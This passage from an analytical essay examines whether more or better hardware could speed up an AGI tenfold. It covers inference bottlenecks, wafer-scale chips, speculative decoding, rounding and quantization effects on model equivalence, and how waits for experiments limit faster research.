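| GPT-4, 16-bit, from an unofficial account of its design | 61 (100) | 106 (460) |

These models run 1.6 to 2 times as fast on the fastest setup as on the economical one. The fastest setups also use all their chips for a single chain of thought, while the economical ones share them among 58 to 247 chains. If an AGI already ran at a commercially sensible speed, adding more chips of the same kind would speed it up far less than tenfold.

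These models are old, and newer chips have faster memory and links, so the table is a poor guide to how fast an AGI would run. The mechanism behind it still applies to newer hardware, because any design that divides each layer among chips has to combine the results before the next layer can start.

Faster links can move the limit a long way. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, assumed that an exchange among 17 to 128 chips takes only 1.5 microseconds in total, however many of them take part. They based this on the fastest links that engineers had demonstrated, and ignored delays in software. With short inputs, their model gives these top speeds in tokens per second:

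| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

With sixteen times as many chips, the 70-billion-parameter model runs 4.3 times as fast, the 405-billion-parameter model 9 times and DeepSeek-V3 almost 13 times. Larger models gain more because they have more weights to divide among the chips for each exchange. Erdil's formula predicts the same pattern. No model slows down within this range, but the study could not have shown a slowdown because it assumes that an exchange takes the same time however many chips are involved. Davies and colleagues did not divide layers among more than 128 chips because they expected exchanges in larger groups to cause excessive delays.

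Amdahl's law limits even these idealised chips. At three exchanges per layer, the 70-billion-parameter model spends 0.36 milliseconds per token on exchanges, about three quarters of its total time on 128 chips. If reading the weights took no time, the model would reach about 2,800 tokens per second instead of 2,100. More arithmetic power would help even less, because a single chain uses at most one per cent of what the chips already have. Davies and colleagues thought that future hardware could easily pass 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms.

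### More hardware or better hardware

In the argument, "added hardware" could mean more chips of the same kind or a switch to different ones. Adding more of the same chips raises the speed only up to *n*\*, but switching to better chips can raise the maximum speed.

In the simple formula, the highest speed for a large model rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth and the two-thirds power of the speed of each hop. Doubling the bandwidth raises the top speed by about 26 per cent, and halving the time per hop raises it by about 59 per cent. Erdil found some support for the cube-root relationship in Groq's chips, which store weights in memory with about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100's. Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips, compared with the 2.9 times implied by the cube root of 24.

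Successive Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the A100 and H100, combined several improvements, and Erdil estimated that each generation raised speed by about 25 per cent at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take more than ten generations. An owner willing to pay more per token could get part of that gain sooner, but the estimated top speed for Llama 3 70B rose only from 105 tokens per second on the V100 to 152 on the H100.

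Later hardware may have done better. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that a newer Nvidia system, which links 72 chips closely, delivers 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each gets 120. These throughput gains don't measure how much the top speed of one chain has improved. But the newer system's advantage grows as the required speed rises, as one would expect if close links matter most when chips have little time to exchange results.

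Larger models run more slowly, even when each uses the number of chips that makes it fastest. If engineers deepen and widen a model in the usual proportions, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model a hundred times as large would run at a tenth of the speed. Erdil compared this rule with published results for three sizes of Google's PaLM model. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token, and it would not hold exactly for an AGI with a different design.

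#### Weights that stay on the wafer

Cerebras has changed the hardware more radically. Chip makers normally print many chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cut them apart, but Cerebras (2026) uses nearly the whole wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small processors with 44 gigabytes of fast memory spread among them, and the weights stay beside the processors that use them. The total memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100.

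A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras assigns successive layers to successive wafers. Each wafer runs its layers and passes a list of numbers, the activations, to the next, until the last wafer produces the token. The activations are tiny compared with the weights. According to Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 70B occupies four wafers, so each token needs only a few transfers between wafers instead of hundreds of exchanges among separate chips. The exchanges within a layer still happen, but over short wires on the same wafer.

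At full bandwidth, one pass over the 140 gigabytes of Llama weights would take less than 7 microseconds. That would allow 150,000 tokens per second if nothing else took time, but Cerebras offers speeds of several hundred to a few thousand. Something other than total memory bandwidth must therefore limit these systems, such as the movement of data across each wafer and between wafers.

Adding more wafers does not remove those delays. Each wafer can send and receive only 150 gigabytes per second, one sixth of what the links on a recent Nvidia chip can carry. Xie and colleagues conclude that this rules out splitting a layer across wafers, and that each wafer added to hold a larger model delays every token by a fixed amount. The extra wafers let the system hold more weights or, if enough chains are in progress at once, raise its throughput. If a model already fits on one set of wafers, a second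 set can run a second copy.

The company also can't easily put more memory on each wafer. The first version held 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third 44, even though the third used a newer manufacturing process. Memory cells of this type have almost stopped shrinking, and Xie and colleagues expect the next system to have faster processors but the same 44 gigabytes. An AGI with a trillion 16-bit weights would need at least 46 such wafers just to store its weights.

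Moving from ordinary chips to wafers could therefore make an AGI much faster, if its software ran well on both. This gain would come only once, and afterwards the owners would again depend on better designs for more speed, or would have to spend their money on copies of the AGI.

### Brain-like designs, bandwidth and light

All the limits above come from one family of models on existing chips. In 2011, before those models existed, Loosemore and Goertzel considered whether bandwidth or the speed of light would limit a more general kind of AGI, and concluded that neither would matter much at first.

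They distinguished bandwidth between AGIs from bandwidth inside one. Bandwidth between AGIs seemed unlikely to matter, because so many research problems divide into parts that separate AGIs could work on independently. They worried more about bandwidth inside a single AGI. If its working memory required every component to communicate with every other, ten times as many components would need about a hundred times as many links. That could make the working memory very hard to enlarge, and so limit the AGI's depth of thought.

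But Loosemore and Goertzel expected speed to improve by several orders of magnitude before any such limit applied. An AGI that copied the brain's high-level organisation and used components as slow as neurons would exchange packets of information about once a millisecond. Electronic components could exchange them much faster. Loosemore and Goertzel called a thousandfold gain from silicon and copper a conservative estimate.

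They made a similar argument about the speed of light. For it to limit such a machine early on, the brain's design would have to be near two limits at once. Biology would have to be limiting the brain now, and signal delays would have to limit any electronic version just as it began to overtake the brain. They found this implausible because evolution worked only with cells, so the limits of silicon could not have shaped the brain's design.

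The physics supports them, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and 300 metres in a microsecond. A machine could therefore fill a large building and still exchange packets a thousand times as often as the brain does. Present AI hardware is also far from this limit. Light crosses a three-metre row of equipment in 10 nanoseconds, while each hop in Erdil's example takes a hundred times as long because of the electronics and software at either end. If hops took only 10 nanoseconds and nothing else limited the speed, his formula would give Llama 3 70B a top speed of about 4,500 tokens per second on some 560 H100s, instead of 235 on 26.

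Delays in the electronics limit the speedup more than the speed of light does. If each exchange in a brain-like AGI took the 6.8 microseconds that Nvidia's software needs just to start one, the machine could make about 150 exchanges per millisecond, so it could run at most about 150 times as fast as the brain. Specialised links can be much faster. Davies and colleagues cite a computer that passes data between neighbouring chips in 50 nanoseconds.

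Memory bandwidth could be a greater obstacle. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. A machine that stored one byte for each connection and read them all every millisecond would need about 30,000 H100s to match a person's speed, and 30 million to run a thousand times as fast. A real design might avoid most of that reading, because only a small share of neurons fire in any given millisecond. Still, even if signals could travel much faster in a machine than in neurons, it doesn't follow that memory could supply the data fast enough.

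Loosemore and Goertzel based the room for speedup they describe on a comparison of silicon with neurons. An AGI that already runs on silicon may have used up much of silicon's advantage in reaching human speed, especially if it needs far more computation than a brain for each thought. How much its owners can gain by adding machines depends on how far the AGI is from the limits of its own hardware.

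### Which designs would gain most

An AGI might scale better or worse than today's language models. In Erdil's analysis, depth limits speed more than width does. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time per token, while doubling the width of each layer, which quadruples its weights, raises that time by only about 60 per cent. This is because chips can split the work of a wider layer between them, but must compute the layers one after another.

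Looped models are deep in this sense even when they are small. They apply the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, which lets them do more processing with fewer weights. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) measured two of them. Ouro-2.6B applies layers 192 times per token, compared with 80 in Llama 3 70B, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. It reached only 18 per cent of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow, and the chip was idle 65 per cent of the time, mostly because of the overhead of starting many short tasks. Huginn-3.5B reached 74 per cent of its bandwidth limit. Better software could remove much of Ouro's idle time, but an AGI that thought by looping many times would still have a long sequence of steps that extra chips couldn't shorten.

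A long memory also slows a model, because for each new token it has to read stored information about all the earlier ones. With 100,000 earlier tokens, Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, has to read 36 gigabytes of this information in addition to its weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores the same information in about a sixth of the space. Chips can split this reading among them, as they do with the weights, so an AGI with a large memory might run more slowly at first but gain more from added chips.

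Google's PaLM models run the two halves of each layer side by side, which can reduce the exchanges from four per layer to two. In Erdil's simple formula, this change would take a model like Llama 3 70B from 235 tokens per second on 26 chips to about 360 on 41. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its fastest speed in Erdil's fuller model is slightly higher than that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It uses a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so a single chain needs only a small part of the weights for each token.

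Producing several tokens at a time would use more of the idle arithmetic capacity. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) found that the time an Nvidia chip takes for one pass hardly changes as tokens are added, up to about 128 tokens on an A100 or 256 on the newer H200 and B200. If an AGI could work out ten correct tokens per pass, it would need a tenth as many passes, and the messages between chips would take a tenth as long overall. The essay *LLMs can be faster* suggests further changes, such as letting easy tokens skip the later layers, or running several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keeping the best.

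Most of these are decisions about how to build or train a system. Once an AGI exists, its owners can't make it shallower by buying chips, and retraining it would mean changing more than the hardware. The speedup would therefore depend on whether its makers had already chosen a design whose work divides well among chips. A system that explored thousands of independent lines of reasoning and only occasionally compared them could become nearly ten times as fast on ten times as many ordinary chips. If it reasoned in one long chain through a deep network, and already ran at a good speed, the same purchase might not even double its speed.

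## Whether the faster system is the same system

Premise 2 requires the AGI to remain equally intelligent when its owners speed it up. Only some ways of speeding up a language model meet this condition. Spreading the same weights over more or faster chips, sharing the chips among fewer users, and drafting tokens in advance leave the model's probabilities unchanged in principle. Switching to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, or cutting the reasoning short changes them, usually for the worse.

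### Speed from the same weights

When several chips split a grid of weights, they do the same multiplications and additions as one chip would. Faster memory only brings the weights to the processors sooner. If chips did exact arithmetic, both changes would meet the condition perfectly.

Smaller batches would too. A batch is the group of chains of thought that share each reading of the weights. Each chain also needs its own stored information about earlier tokens, so a pass takes longer with 200 chains than with 20. Cutting the batch gives each remaining user more tokens per second, but each chip does less total work, so the operator has to buy more chips to serve the same number of users.

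Speculative decoding looks more suspicious, because it brings in a second and less intelligent model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, started from the fact that a small model can guess many of a large model's tokens. The large model can check several guesses in about the time it needs to write one token, since its chips have arithmetic capacity to spare. Each round goes as follows:

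1. The small "draft" model writes the next few tokens, one after another. For each position it has a probability *q*(*x*) for every possible token *x*.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities *p*(*x*) for each of those positions and for the one after the last.
3. Going through the draft in order, the program keeps each token with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). It always keeps a token that the large model rates at least as probable as the draft model does.
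4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement for the rejected token, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)).
5. If it has rejected nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

The rule in step 4 is what makes the output match the large model. A token *x* can come out in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the program keep it, which happens with probability *q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), or simply min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate *α*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *α*, the program draws a replacement. The quantities max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) equal *p*(*x*) − min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) and add up to 1 − *α*, so the total probability of *x* is

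min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + (1 − *α*) × [*p*(*x*) − min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))] / (1 − *α*) = *p*(*x*)

The same holds at every position, so the system produces whole texts with the same probabilities as the large model. A poor draft model reduces the speed but doesn't change these probabilities.

Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The large model gives each a 50 per cent chance, while the draft model gives "yes" 70 per cent and "no" 30. The program keeps every drafted "no", which accounts for 30 per cent of cases. It keeps a drafted "yes" five times out of seven, which accounts for another 50 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, it rejects a "yes" and replaces it with "no", the only token to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Each answer therefore comes out half the time, just as it would if the large model were running alone.

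The acceptance rate in this example is 80 per cent. If it is the same at every position and the draft is five tokens long, a round yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁵ = 3.69 tokens on average. If each drafted token also takes 5 per cent as long as a pass of the large model, the round lasts 1.25 passes and the system runs 2.95 times as fast. An AGI that wrote 50 tokens per second would write about 148. Longer drafts don't help much, because a round cannot average more than five tokens at this acceptance rate. On an 11-billion-parameter model, Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times. They got 1.25 times using a simple table of which token tends to follow which as the draft model.

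Owners can get this gain only once, and an AGI in commercial use would probably have it from the start. Erdil's top speeds for existing models already include it.

Programmers can also break the guarantee, deliberately or by accident. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes the test in step 3 when the large model is uncertain, so the proof above no longer applies. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found existing programs that, when running many chains at once, misnumbered token positions or mishandled stored information about earlier tokens.

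### How rounding changes answers

*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) describes essentially the same method but states the guarantee more carefully, as holding "within hardware numerics". Chips round their results, and most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds heavily. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078.

Because of rounding, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. More chips, a different chip, a different batch size or a drafted block of tokens can all change the order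 in which a program adds the terms of a long sum. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a way to verify what a provider's machines have run, lists the division of a layer among chips as one of the causes.

Such errors matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one configuration, but on another it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. A program that always takes the most probable token then writes a different word, and everything after it may differ too.

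Methods that speed up a language model often change its answers. Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, had a model with 0.6 billion parameters answer 150 questions in up to 128 tokens each, always taking the most probable token. Checking four drafted tokens at a time changed 60 per cent of the answers compared with writing one token at a time, and running four questions as a batch changed 69 per cent. Repeating the original set-up on 60 of the questions changed no answers. Wherever the texts first differed, the most probable token was at most about one and a half times as probable as the second.

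Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a speculative decoding method that its developers call strictly lossless. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, it reproduced the original model's text for 45 per cent of 1,190 prompts. The figure was 88 per cent for correcting English grammar, where there is usually one right answer, and 11 per cent for English poetry. The overall figure rose to 87 per cent in a 16-bit format with finer steps and to 100 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Scores on ordinary tasks did not fall systematically even in BF16.

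Read literally, the same-intelligence condition rules out these systems, but the slow system also often differs from itself when its hardware or batch size changes. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 points, about the same spread as 30 coin tosses would give. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was one point. In these experiments, rounding acts like a second source of chance, and nothing suggests that it favours the slow system. A sensible standard is that the fast system should differ from the slow one by no more than the slow one differs from itself when its batch size changes.

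An owner who wants identical text can get it, but with drawbacks. Khan and Navin Kumar R made drafted and undrafted text match on all 100 questions by making every pass the same width, but both versions still differed from text written one token at a time on 66 of them. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size on one type of chip, but this made multiplications about 20 per cent slower.

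### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization means storing numbers, usually the weights, with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. Since the time goes to reading the weights, a single chain could in theory run up to four times as fast. But the rounding is now much coarser, and it changes the weights themselves.

At 8 bits the loss is small. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, in which one 8-bit format lost less accuracy than the tests could detect and another lost 1 to 3 per cent. At 4 bits and below, more depends on the model and the method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tried several methods on reasoning models, with the following results for two of them:

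| Model | Bits per weight | Average score on six reasoning benchmarks | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | – |
| | 4 | 61.2 to 73.2 | +5% to +43% |
| | 3 | 45.7 to 67.1 | +25% to +292% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8 | – |
| | 4 | 74.1 to 77.3 | +4% to +43% |
| | 3 | 64.4 to 74.7 | +19% to +60% |

Most of the benchmarks had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger model clearly loses less performance, and *QuantClaw* (2026) found the same with agents, programs in which a model takes actions through software tools. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost under 2 per cent at 4 bits, and one with 9 billion lost about 3 to 4 per cent.

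The last column of the table is a problem for anyone who wants speed. Lian and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of a model typically writes 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as the original. If it also needs 10 per cent more tokens to finish a task, a 1.3-fold speedup falls to 1.18-fold. On one benchmark, the 4-bit version of the smaller model took 292 seconds, while the original took 285. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) traces similar losses to malformed commands, wrong answers and agents rerunning tests that had already passed.

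A model can also be damaged with little change in its score. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, had agents handle simulated customer-service cases for a telecoms company. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases at 16 bits and 65.4 per cent at 4 bits. But the share of its commands that called a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. The benchmark allows ten failed commands before ending a case, which was usually enough for the agent to recover. If we count only successes with two or fewer failed commands, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grows from about one point to nearly 17. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely called missing tools at 16 bits and hardly changed at 4. An AGI might therefore look unharmed in software work, where it can retry, but do noticeably worse in a laboratory where every failed attempt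 uses up a sample.

### Smaller models and less reasoning

A smaller model is faster because there are fewer weights to read. Developers often train it by distillation, which means teaching it to imitate a larger model's outputs. It may be excellent for its size, but it is a different model, with its own curve of success rate against tokens used.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, which is faster than its programming model GPT‑5.3‑Codex but is not the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Spark as "a smaller version of GPT‑5.3‑Codex" and gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI does not say that it distilled the model. Spark makes minimal edits by default and runs no tests unless asked, and at launch it handled only text. The programmer Simon Willison, who had early access, warned in *Introducing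 GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that, despite the name, it was "not purely an accelerated alternative".

The size of the loss depends on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports scores from OpenAI's charts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Spark scored 58.4 per cent and the full model 77.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, Spark reached similar accuracy in two to three minutes, while the full model took 15 to 17. OpenAI also evaluated Spark's safety separately, as one would for a new system, and judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching the company's "high" threshold for dangerous capability in cybersecurity or biology.

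Shortening the reasoning leaves the weights unchanged but moves the system back along its performance curve. In the programming experiment described earlier, stopping after one attempt lowered the score by about 21 percentage points, though on easy problems the time saved may be worth the loss. This kind of speedup doesn't support the hardware argument, because an owner can shorten the reasoning without buying anything.

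### Services that claim no loss

Two of the leading AI companies sell extra speed and say that the model is the same. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output tokens per second on some Claude models, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Anthropic attributes the gain to a faster inference configuration but doesn't specify which. Smaller batches and more aggressive speculative decoding would both fit that description. Customers can change fast mode separately from the "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

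OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. OpenAI presents Ultrafast as the same model but doesn't discuss weights or precision. Cerebras, which supplies the wafer-sized chips, states that the model is not smaller, distilled or quantized, and that it uses the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as the standard service.

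If that is right, customers can already buy a leading model running at more than ten times the speed with no loss of intelligence. The speed-up came from a different kind of chip, so it supports the five-week scenario only for owners whose AGI does not already run on the fastest hardware.

VentureBeat (2026) reported that an outside benchmarking company, Artificial Analysis, measured another model on Cerebras machines, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens per second. This was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider and 23 times as fast as the median. The weights take up 4 bits each, but this loses nothing relative to the original, because Moonshot released them in that form. Cerebras also used speculative decoding. The test measured speed, so it does not show whether the answers are as good as other providers'.

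There is much less independent evidence on quality. For fast mode it seems to consist of users' anecdotes, and the detailed claim about Ultrafast comes from Cerebras, which sells the hardware. Cerebras timed the two versions of Sol on tasks matched for quality, which is a reasonable way to compare speed but can't reveal a difference in quality. I see no particular reason to doubt either company, since unchanged weights on faster hardware should behave as they describe, but customers mostly have to trust their claims.

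### How to test for equality

The obvious ways to test whether a faster system is still the same system are unreliable. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that requiring identical text rejects sound systems because of rounding, while comparing task scores lets faulty ones through.

A better method is to compare the two systems' next-token probabilities at every position, giving both the same preceding text each time. An early difference then cannot affect later comparisons. *FACT* (2026) compared speculative with ordinary decoding in this way. With 32-bit numbers, they agreed at all 52,224 positions tested. In BF16, they agreed at 12,672 of 12,800, and about 92 per cent of the disagreements came at exact ties. One disagreement per hundred positions is enough to change roughly 72 per cent of 128-token answers, which is close to what Khan and Navin Kumar R found with a different model. Disagreements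 where there was no near-tie would reveal a quantized or distilled model. The operator can run this test easily, but customers need access to the probabilities, and many services return only text.

A tester who has only the output text can still compare many samples. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) pooled about 9,200 tokens from each of two systems, one with speculative decoding and one without, and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. This test would catch a crude fault, but it is weak evidence about reasoning because a good proof and a bad one can use the same words equally often.

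Testers who compare scores should ask how large a loss their test could have missed. Jang and colleagues addressed this with an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance and checks whether the data exclude any larger difference. For Gemma-4-31B on the telecoms cases, 456 runs per version were enough to exclude a change of more than 7.5 points. Narrower margins require more questions. If each system is right about half the time and their errors are independent, estimating the difference to within one point takes about 13,500 questions per system. Giving both systems the same questions reduces the number, but not to the few dozen that people often use.

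Small losses in accuracy could matter a good deal when an AGI does a year of research. If a project has a thousand steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right finishes 37 per cent of such projects, while one that gets 99.8 per cent right finishes 14 per cent. Few short tests would reveal the difference. Errors do less damage in real projects because researchers find and fix them, so the sensible test is a long project of the kind the owners have in mind, run several times at each speed.

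Moving an AGI to new machines usually means new software, so there is also a practical reason to test the whole service and not just the weights. Khan and Navin Kumar R cite a comparison of five inference programs running the same weights on the same hardware, where the choice of program shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

### A system that learns or acts as it runs

The tests above compare answers to fixed inputs. An AGI would probably also learn from its work, so its answers would depend on its past experience. The same-intelligence condition can cover this if we treat the system's memory as part of the input and keep the rule for updating that memory (or the weights) the same. Given the same history, the fast system would then reach the same state as the slow one, only sooner.

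In practice the faster system won't have the same history, because a sped-up agent gets less information per hour of its own time, as Hutter noted. Suppose an engineer answers the AGI's questions once a day. After a month, an AGI running ten times as fast has done as much thinking as the slow one does in ten months, but it has received 30 answers instead of 300. The slow AGI never has the same mixture of experience as the fast one. Whether this is harmful depends on the subject. In mathematics, where a system can check its own proofs, the extra practice may help, but in a field where only the engineer can point out its errors, the AGI may spend the month reinforcing a mistake.

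Rounding errors also matter more in a system that updates its weights. In a fixed model they usually do no lasting damage, because the next question starts afresh. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and adjusts its weights according to the results. Khan and Navin Kumar R describe a known mismatch there, in which the program that generates the practice text and the program that computes the adjustments can assign different probabilities to the same token. These errors feed into the weights and can accumulate. Two slow copies would drift apart in the same way, so drift alone doesn't mean that the faster one has become less intelligent. The owners would have to check whether it still learns as well.

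Acting in real time raises a simpler problem. The faster AGI can think more before each deadline, so it will often choose differently, and probably better. But it may have learnt timing habits that no longer work. Suppose it has learnt to restart a server, think for about 1,000 tokens, and then check whether the server is running. At 50 tokens per second, it checks after 20 seconds and finds the server running. At 500 tokens per second, it checks after two seconds, finds the server still down, and may conclude that the restart failed. Its weights and reasoning haven't changed, and giving it a clock and letting it wait could be enough to fix the problem.

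## From faster thought to faster results

Premise 3 is that a mind ten times as fast gets its results ten times as soon. Cerebras has provided some direct evidence on this by timing one model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, on the same jobs with OpenAI's standard service and its faster Ultrafast service.

### The same tasks at two speeds

Ultrafast produces tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but tasks sped up less. Sol finished 5.6 times as fast on a sample from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents. It finished 6.9 times as fast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At that rate, an hour's work on the exam questions would take just under nine minutes, about twice as long as if the work had sped up 14 times.

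Amdahl's law can explain the gap if part of each job kept its old speed. Let *u* be that part's share of the original time, and suppose tokens came 14 times as fast throughout. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is then *u* + (1 − *u*)/14. For GDPval this equals 1/5.6, which gives *u* = 0.115. The same calculation for the exam gives 0.079.

| | GDPval tasks | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
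| Measured speed-up | 5.6× | 6.9× |
| Share of the original time that did not speed up | 12% | 8% |
| That part's share of the new, shorter time | 65% | 55% |
| Greatest possible speed-up, if tokens took no time | 9× | 13× |

Ultrafast therefore spends about two thirds of its time on the GDPval tasks doing something other than producing tokens. If Cerebras doubled the token speed again, the overall gain would rise only from 5.6 to 6.8. The company does not break down the remaining time, but it says a complex task can involve many requests to the model, with calls to software tools in between. A faster model does not shorten the time a tool needs to load a web page, for example.

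The shares in the table are rough and may be too high, because they use the top speed-up of 14 times rather than an average. If tokens came only eight times as fast on these tasks, the part that did not speed up would be 6 per cent for GDPval and 2 per cent for the exam, and the limits would rise to about 16 and 44 times. Cerebras sells the hardware, does not give the number of tasks it timed, and warns that speed improvements vary with the workload. The exam result covers only work the model completed successfully.

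If the same shares are taken at face value, a tenfold gain in token speed would make the work 4.9 times faster overall on the GDPval tasks and 5.8 times faster on the exam questions. A year of such work would take nine to eleven weeks, instead of the five it would take if everything sped up tenfold. The owners of a fast model could shorten some of the remaining waits by speeding up its tools, much of which is ordinary programming, but research often involves waits that programming can't remove.

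### Waiting for experiments

A machine-learning researcher may wait weeks for a training run. A biologist waits for cells to divide, and a chip designer waits months for a factory to produce samples. All of them wait for colleagues, suppliers and regulators. An AGI could work on something else while it waited, so its total output might still grow a lot. But if a result needs twenty experiments, each designed using the results of the one before, it can't arrive until the twentieth has finished.

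Suppose each of those twenty rounds takes two days of thought and three days of experiment, or 100 days in all. An AGI that thinks ten times as fast needs 64 days, and one that thinks infinitely fast still needs 60.

It could do better by thinking more between experiments. If it thought for a full day in each round, it would do as much thinking as it used to do in ten days. If that let it learn the same things from half as many experiments, the project would take 40 days. That would be a 2.5-fold speedup, well short of tenfold but more than the 1.6-fold speedup from doing the same thinking sooner.

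The amount of this waiting depends on the field. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because little limits it except how fast mathematicians think. He put high-energy physics and parts of astronomy at the other, because researchers there depend on particle accelerators and space telescopes. He argued that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be held up by limited telescope time.

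Yudkowsky thought most fields were closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the main limit, their owners would run them around the clock, as they do with accelerators. This is a good argument that faster thought would bring some gain, but not a tenfold one. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week could run its instruments for 168, or 4.2 times as long. If the instruments also stand idle for half of the working day, the factor rises to 8.4. After that, the laboratory needs more instruments or faster ones. The gain is also smaller for experiments that already run unattended overnight, such as growing cultures.

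#### Better thinking and faster experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel replied to the objection about slow experiments by questioning whether they have to be slow. Someone studying how chips are made might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer experimenter might get the same information much faster from a set of "micro-experiments". They also expected nanoscale engineering to speed up many processes, and saw no physical limit on the speed of experiments that was close to present speeds.

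In the example above, cutting each experiment from three days to half a day would let the fast AGI finish in 14 days, about a seventh of the time the slow one took with the original experiments. Such speedups have some precedent. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, and a modern machine can read a human genome in about a day, though inventing and building those machines took many years. Some questions also require waiting. A trial of whether a drug prevents relapse within five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

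It is hard to defend premise 3 with this reply because Loosemore and Goertzel were writing about an AGI that might become more intelligent as well as faster. An AGI that has only become faster is limited to experiments it could already have designed with more time. It may still find many ingenious ones, since it could do a year's thinking about a single experiment in five weeks.

Their second argument is that it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits of both scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time. Research projects are already short of good scientists, and companies complain that research staff are expensive, not that experiments are too slow. With twice as many scientists, some would surely find faster methods, so experiments must not yet be as fast as they can be.

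The coincidence is less odd than it looks, because a well-run laboratory hires scientists until spending on another one would add no more than spending the same money on equipment. Scientists and equipment will then be scarce at the same time. The argument also doesn't show how far away the limit is. Few people complain today about experiments that take up a tenth of a project's time, but those experiments would take up more than half of it once the rest of the work ran ten times as fast.

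Loosemore and Goertzel concluded that a sufficiently improved AGI might produce a thousand years of science and technology in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor. Proving premise 3 would mostly mean showing that this condition holds.

#### Building faster instruments

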